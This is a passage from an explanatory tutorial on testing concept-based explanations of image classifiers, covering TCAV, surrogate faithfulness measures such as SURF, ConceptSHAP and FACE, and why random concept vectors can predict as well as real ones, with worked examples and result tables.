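In the small case, painting out the stripes moves the activation by −1.41 along the difference of means. Moving it by that amount along the CAV lowers the logit by 2, as much as the edit does. With the direction (1, 0), the activation moves by −1 and the logit doesn't change, so the test correctly rejects that direction.

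| Effect of editing the stripes | Effect of moving along the CAV | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Similar, picture by picture | The network uses stripes, and the CAV captures much of how it does so |
| Clear | No better than the control vectors | The network uses stripes, but the CAV misses the part it uses or a backup hides the effect |
| None | Clear | The CAV includes another attribute, or the step produces unnatural activations |
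| None | None | The edits give no evidence that the network uses stripes in these pictures |

The third row describes a false TCAV result that the significance test would not catch. This row applies only if the edits move the activation some distance along the CAV, because otherwise the third step hardly moves it. If they don't, the user can instead take the step size from swaps between striped and unstriped pictures.

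For some concepts, such as a person's profession, nobody can make an edit that changes only the concept. The user can still swap values along the CAV and compare the results with those from the control vectors. A positive result supports the claim that moving activations along the CAV raises the logit, but whether the CAV represents the named concept still depends on the examples the user chose.

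## Testing whether a set of concepts reproduces the model's predictions

Changing one concept at a time can show that the concept matters, but not whether the user has found all the concepts that do. Suppose an explanation of "zebra" lists stripes, hooves and grass, with a weight for each. If the network relies on these concepts in these proportions and on little else, then someone who knows only how strongly each concept is present in a picture should be able to predict the network's output. A surrogate is a model that makes this prediction. The simplest one is a weighted sum:

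Predicted logit = α₁*c*₁ + α₂*c*₂ + … + α*ₖcₖ* + *b*

Here each *c* is the activation's value along one CAV, *v* · *a*, each α is that concept's importance in the explanation, and *b* is a constant.

### Completeness and agreement with the network

Yeh and colleagues proposed an early test of this kind in 2020, as part of a method called ConceptSHAP. Their surrogate is a small neural network that turns the concept values back into an activation, which then passes through the original network's remaining layers. According to Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, the completeness score is

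Completeness = (accuracy of the surrogate − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the network − accuracy of guessing)

If the network is right 95% of the time, the surrogate 90% and guessing 1%, completeness is 89/94, or about 0.95. (The completeness of integrated gradients is a different property.)

Both accuracies are measured against the true labels, so the score doesn't measure whether the surrogate agrees with the network. Suppose the network and the surrogate each classify 90 of 100 pictures correctly but make their mistakes on different pictures. Completeness is 1, even though they disagree on 20 pictures, including all 10 that the network gets wrong. A user who wants to know why the network makes mistakes needs a surrogate that makes the same mistakes.

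### How earlier measures hide a poor explanation

Kumar and Ahuja study methods that discover concepts automatically. These methods look for recurring directions in a network's activations, for example by clustering them, and people then look at matching pictures to see what each direction represents. No user chooses a concept set. Kumar and Ahuja describe any test of such an explanation by two choices: a surrogate that turns the explanation into a predicted output, and a metric that compares this with the network's output. In the tests they reviewed, nearly every method had its own:

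| Method | Test of faithfulness |
|---|---|
| ACE | Grey out the concept's pixels and record the accuracy |
| MCD | Fill in the concept's pixels from their surroundings and record the accuracy |
| HU-MCD | Mask the concept's pixels and record the accuracy |
| CDISCO | Grey out pixels, or set weights to zero, and record the accuracy |
| CRAFT | Set the concept's value to zero, rebuild the activation and record the logit |
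| ICE | Rebuild the activation from the concepts and compare the outputs |
| ConceptSHAP | Rebuild the activation with a trained network and record the accuracy |

The first five delete concepts, usually starting with the most important, and treat a large drop in performance as a sign of faithfulness. Kumar and Ahuja reject these tests because setting a concept to zero may not remove it cleanly, and because deletion can produce activations or pictures unlike any real ones. Unnatural activations matter less in the layer they study, the network's last, because the output is a linear function of that layer's activations, as Kumar, Dalal and Ahuja (2025) acknowledge in an earlier preprint, *Towards Spatially-Aware and Optimally Faithful Concept-Based Explanations*.

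ICE and ConceptSHAP use surrogates, which can learn relationships between concepts that the explanation leaves out. In the earlier example of matching halves, the logit is *a*₁ · *a*₂. If an explanation lists the concepts "left half light" and "right half light" with equal importance, a small neural network can learn to multiply the two values, so the explanation gets a perfect score. But a reader who adds up the concepts gets the wrong answer, because the explanation leaves out the requirement that the halves match.

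Neither surrogate uses the concepts' importances, so swapping the importance of stripes with that of grass would not change the score. Both also compare outputs only for the true or the predicted class. Kumar and Ahuja therefore want a surrogate that is as simple as possible, uses every part of the explanation, and must reproduce the outputs for all classes.

### A surrogate with nothing to train

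Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), uses the weighted sum from the start of this section, with the importances exactly as the explanation gives them. The sum takes its form from the network's last layer, which computes each class's logit as *w* · *a* + *b*. Dividing *w* by its length gives a vector that works like a CAV, and the length works like that CAV's importance.

SURF has two metrics. The logit error is the average absolute difference between the predicted and actual logits, over all classes and pictures. The probability error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual probabilities, averaged over pictures, so it runs from 0 to 1. If the network gives three classes 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the surrogate gives them 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the probability error is 0.1 even though the top class is right. A surrogate that adds 3 to every one of the network's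 logits has a logit error of 3 but a probability error of 0, because the probabilities don't change.

To check the measures themselves, Kumar and Ahuja built three explanations whose order of faithfulness they knew in advance. The network was a ResNet-50 that recognises the 101 kinds of object in the Caltech-101 dataset. The first explanation consisted of each class's own weight vector, with its length as the importance. The second kept the vectors but drew the importances at random between 0 and 1, and the third drew the vectors at random too. These are the probability errors that each surrogate produced:

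| Explanation | SURF | ICE | ConceptSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own weights | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Same vectors, random importances | 0.862 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Random vectors and importances | 0.883 | 0.882 | 0.125 |

Only SURF gives the expected order. ICE's surrogate misses the random importances, and ConceptSHAP's does best with the explanation that should be worst.

ConceptSHAP probably fails on the network's own weights because training doesn't find the perfect solution, which is to multiply the concept value by a fixed vector whose dot product with each class's weights equals the length of those weights. With 101 classes and 2,048 units, such a vector nearly always exists, and the surrogate is flexible enough to use it. SURF passes the check by construction. It has the same form as the network's last layer, so its error on that layer's own weights must be zero, and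 its result changes when the importances are random because its formula includes them. The check therefore doesn't show that SURF would correctly rank two plausible explanations.

### How seven methods scored

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven methods, using five concepts per output. They explained the object network, a network that predicts attributes of celebrity faces, and one that estimates a person's age. SAE stands for sparse autoencoder.

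| Method | Logit error, objects | Probability error, objects | Same top class, objects | Accuracy, face attributes | Error, age (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% | 50.7% | 32.6 |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% | 76.1% | – |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% | 19.6% | – |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% | 51.0% | – |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% | 96.6% | – |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% | – | – |
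| SAE | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% | 81.9% | 3.67 |

They conclude that none of the methods is faithful. The fully random explanation from their check had a logit error of 3.17, lower than those of the first four methods, even though it had only one vector per class.

Part of the error may come from the scale of the importances. CRAFT's importances, for example, measure how much the output varies with each concept, and they weren't designed to be multiplied by concept values and added up. The benchmark shows that combining the numbers in such an explanation this way doesn't reproduce the network's output, but the concepts may still contain the information needed to predict it. Scale can't explain all of the error, because multiplying all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change their order, and the rank correlation between the surrogate's and the network's outputs was only 0.09 for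 ICE and 0.37 for the SAE.

Kumar and Ahuja suggest another cause. Most of the methods find each class's concepts using only pictures of that class, so the concepts for "chair" may give meaningless values for a picture of a dolphin. The surrogate still needs those values to predict the low "chair" logit. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily as concepts were added, and their gains levelled off.

The ranking was fairly stable across networks. Kumar and colleagues also report results for two other object-recognition networks, VGG11 and Inception v3. The SAE had the lowest errors in both, though its probability error in VGG11 was still 0.57.

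In the preprint, Kumar and colleagues searched directly for the concepts that minimised an earlier version of their measure, and cut the error by at least 30% compared with the best existing method. But low error doesn't guarantee that the concepts are interpretable. The error is exactly zero when the only concept for "zebra" is the network's own weight vector for "zebra", yet a reader learns nothing from that vector about which features the network uses to recognise zebras. Kumar and Ahuja therefore recommend assessing interpretability alongside SURF.

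### What carries over to a user's own CAVs

SURF needs only concept vectors and their importances, so it works equally well for CAVs fitted to a user's examples. However, TCAV doesn't supply suitable importances. In the last layer, a single CAV's TCAV score is always 0 or 1, so it is not useful as a weight.

The conceptual sensitivity, *w* · *v*, is a better choice. If the CAVs are perpendicular and have length 1, using their sensitivities as importances reproduces exactly the part of *w* that lies in the space they span. If the activations also vary equally in every direction, then

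Share of the logit's variance explained = sum of the squared cosines between *w* and each CAV

Five CAVs that each have a cosine of 0.3 with *w* explain 5 × 0.09, or 45%, of the variance.

When CAVs overlap, the surrogate counts the same effect more than once, as Visual-TCAV does. Suppose *w* is exactly the CAV for "car", and the CAV for "wheel" has a cosine of 0.9 with it, so the sensitivities are 1 and 0.9. For an activation of 1 along the "car" vector, the surrogate predicts 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.81 instead of 1. Fitting all the importances together by least squares corrects this, but it also lets the surrogate partly compensate for bad concepts.

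A TCAV result can be correct even when the surrogate score is poor. Stripes may raise a zebra classifier's logit even if stripes, dots and zigzags together explain little of it. The surrogate score measures how close the list of concepts is to complete, and a user who tests those three concepts doesn't claim that the classifier uses nothing else. SURF is also limited to the last layer, because in earlier layers the logit is not a weighted sum of the activations.

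### A small reconstruction error can change the prediction

In any layer, a user can rebuild the activation from the concepts and pass it through the rest of the network. It is tempting to judge the concepts by how close the rebuilt activation is to the original, but Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, explain why this isn't enough. If the reconstruction changes an activation *a* by a small error δ, then to first order

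*h*(*a* + δ) − *h*(*a*) ≈ ∇*h*(*a*) · δ

The change in the logit depends on the direction of the error as well as its size. With a gradient of (0.1, 10), an error of (1, 0) raises the logit by 0.1, while an error of (0, −0.1), a tenth the size, lowers it by 1. If the next class's logit was 0.5 lower, the second error changes the prediction.

If the last layer is linear, reconstruction error can change a prediction by at most the length of the gradient times the length of the error. Bhusal and colleagues therefore go too far, at least for this case, when they say that a small reconstruction error offers no control over predictions. But the limit can still be large. With a gradient of length 10 and an error of length 0.5, the prediction could change by as much as 5.

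ICE and CRAFT find concepts by non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates every activation as a sum of a few directions in non-negative amounts. The usual version minimises only the reconstruction error, so it favours directions in which the activations vary a lot, whether or not the network uses them. FACE adds a penalty for changing the prediction:

Loss = ½(reconstruction error)² + λ KL(*p*‖*q*)

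Here *p* and *q* are the class probabilities before and after the reconstruction, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*) over the classes. It is zero only when *p* and *q* are identical.

Bhusal and colleagues compared the methods on classes from ImageNet and COCO and on four attributes from CelebA, with 25 concepts per class. The table gives the results for a ResNet-34, with the mean squared reconstruction error first and the divergence second.

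| Data | ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.296, 0.359 | 0.451, 0.240 | 0.497, 0.220 |
| COCO | 0.308, 0.596 | 0.457, 0.600 | 0.462, 0.458 |
| CelebA | 0.148, 0.212 | 0.498, 0.110 | 0.375, 0.021 |

ICE always rebuilt the activations most accurately, but FACE always preserved the predictions best, so the two goals differ. For pictures of trains, the network still classified only 40% of CRAFT's reconstructions correctly, but all of FACE's.

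The penalty also limits how far the probabilities can move. By Pinsker's inequality, the sum of their absolute changes is at most √(2KL). For CelebA, a divergence of 0.021 means at most about 10 percentage points of probability move between classes on average. For ImageNet, the limit is about 33 points, which is a weak guarantee.

FACE minimises the divergence, so a low value is not independent evidence that its concepts are right. FACE also did better than ICE and CRAFT when Bhusal and colleagues deleted the most important concepts, but that test has the problems that Kumar and Ahuja describe. For the class "gray hair", CRAFT's top concept was hair and FACE's was facial features. Bhusal and colleagues take facial features to be what the network relies on, but they report no test, such as recolouring the hair, that would show which concept it uses. Rebuilding the activation doesn't use the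 importance scores, so a good reconstruction doesn't confirm that the concepts are ranked correctly.

### Why random concepts predict well

Post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which Aysel and colleagues tested against human labels, build the surrogate into the prediction, because their new classifier sees only the concept values. Users often judge them by accuracy. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested whether this is justified by replacing the concept vectors with random ones. (Schmalwasser is also the lead author of the FastCAV paper.)

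They did this for CUB, Elements, and two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. As they added random vectors, accuracy approached that of a classifier given the full activation. Models with real concepts did only slightly better than models with the same number of random vectors.

An example with two units shows why. Take the arbitrary vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), and label them "stripes" and "hooves". Their values for an activation (*a*₁, *a*₂) are

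*c*₁ = 0.6*a*₁ + 0.8*a*₂ and *c*₂ = *a*₁

Solving for the activation gives *a*₁ = *c*₂ and *a*₂ = (*c*₁ − 0.6*c*₂)/0.8. If the network's logit is 3*a*₁ − *a*₂, the new classifier can reproduce it exactly as

3.75*c*₂ − 1.25*c*₁

This model makes the same prediction as the network on every input. Its weights seem to show that hooves are evidence for the class and stripes are evidence against it, but the concept labels are meaningless.

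The same argument works in a large layer. Suppose the activations lie in a flat subspace with *m* dimensions, so that *a* = *Uz* for some list *z* of *m* numbers. With *K* random vectors as the rows of a matrix *P*, the concept values are *c* = *PUz*. If *K* is at least *m*, then *PU* almost surely has a left inverse (*PU*)⁺, and

*a* = *U*(*PU*)⁺*c*

The new classifier can therefore recover the activation and apply the network's original weights in a single linear step. Researchers have found that activations often lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the layer has units, so *K* can be much smaller than the number of units. If the surface is curved, the manifold Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma still guarantees that enough random vectors nearly preserve the distances between activations. The number of vectors required grows in proportion to the surface's dimension but only with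 the logarithm of the number of units. Recovering activations that lie near a curved surface may, however, take a nonlinear classifier.

High accuracy is therefore weak evidence for a long list of concepts, but better evidence for a short one if the same number of random vectors does clearly worse. SURF is less vulnerable because it trains nothing, and random vectors scored very poorly in Kumar and Ahuja's check. Fitting the importances by least squares removes this protection, so the result then needs a comparison with random vectors.

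### When the class is right and the concepts are wrong

Schmalwasser and colleagues call a concept vector faithful if its values match the true concept labels on the pictures the model has to classify. This definition covers whether the vector detects the concept, not whether the network uses it. They examine two practices that may make vectors unfaithful, taking concept examples from pictures unlike those in the task and letting a model that connects pictures with text assign the concept labels.

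To measure both, they used Elements pictures that each contain a single object and belong to one of 36 classes. They compared the new classifier, which learns from whatever concept values it gets, with a fixed rule that assigns the correct class when the concept values are correct. Random guessing would be right 3% of the time.

| Source of the examples or labels | Concepts correct | Classes correct, trained classifier | Classes correct, fixed rule |
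|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task pictures, 25% of labels random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task pictures, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task pictures, labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
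| Task pictures, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

None of the failures show up in the trained classifier's accuracy. With vectors fitted to abstract patterns, the classifier makes no mistakes, although the fixed rule assigns the wrong class to four pictures out of five using the same concept values. The percentage of correct concepts can also be misleading. Most concepts are absent from any one picture, so a detector that usually outputs "absent" will often be right, which may explain the 85% for Grounding DINO.

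The fixed rule requires the user to know how concepts determine the class, which is rarely possible outside synthetic data. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore propose a check for the first problem that needs no concept labels from the task. The user trains a classifier to tell the activations of the concept examples from those of the task pictures. If its error rate is *e*, the estimated divergence between the two collections is

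Divergence ≈ 2(1 − 2*e*)

This divergence is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it is always right. In Elements, its correlation with the concept errors on new pictures was above 0.9. TCAV users could run the same check before fitting a CAV to borrowed pictures.

The danger with automatic labels is systematic error, such as marking "boat" wherever there is water. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that wrong labels do no harm if the errors are uncorrelated with every unit's activation. Random flips don't quite meet this condition, because they remove the label where the concept is present and add it where the concept is absent. But they shorten a fitted vector without changing its direction, as random pictures mixed into a concept set do. This is consistent with the 98% in the table.

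They propose measuring both the size of the label errors and their correlation with the activations. The correlation alone is a poor guide. It averaged 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, so they prefer Grounding DINO. But the order was reversed in the test with the fixed rule, with 4% for Grounding DINO, 54% for CLIP and 78% for DINOv3.

### Two explanations that predict equally well

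Even a simple surrogate with no error doesn't single out one set of concepts. Suppose the network's logit is 2*a*₁ + *a*₂. One explanation uses the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another uses (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Both pairs are perpendicular, and in both the importances are 2 and 1:

2 · (0.6, 0.8) + 1 · (0.8, −0.6) = (2, 1)

The two surrogates give the same logit for every activation, so test data cannot distinguish them. If stripes shift activations along (1, 0), "stripes" can be a correct label for the more important concept only in the first surrogate. Choosing between them requires evidence from the examples or from edited pictures about what each vector represents.

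Correlated concepts cause a similar problem when the test pictures rarely show one without the other. If the network uses only stripes, but every striped animal in the test set stands on grass and no other animal does, a surrogate based on grass predicts the network's output just as well as one based on stripes. Painting out the grass would show that the logit doesn't depend on it.
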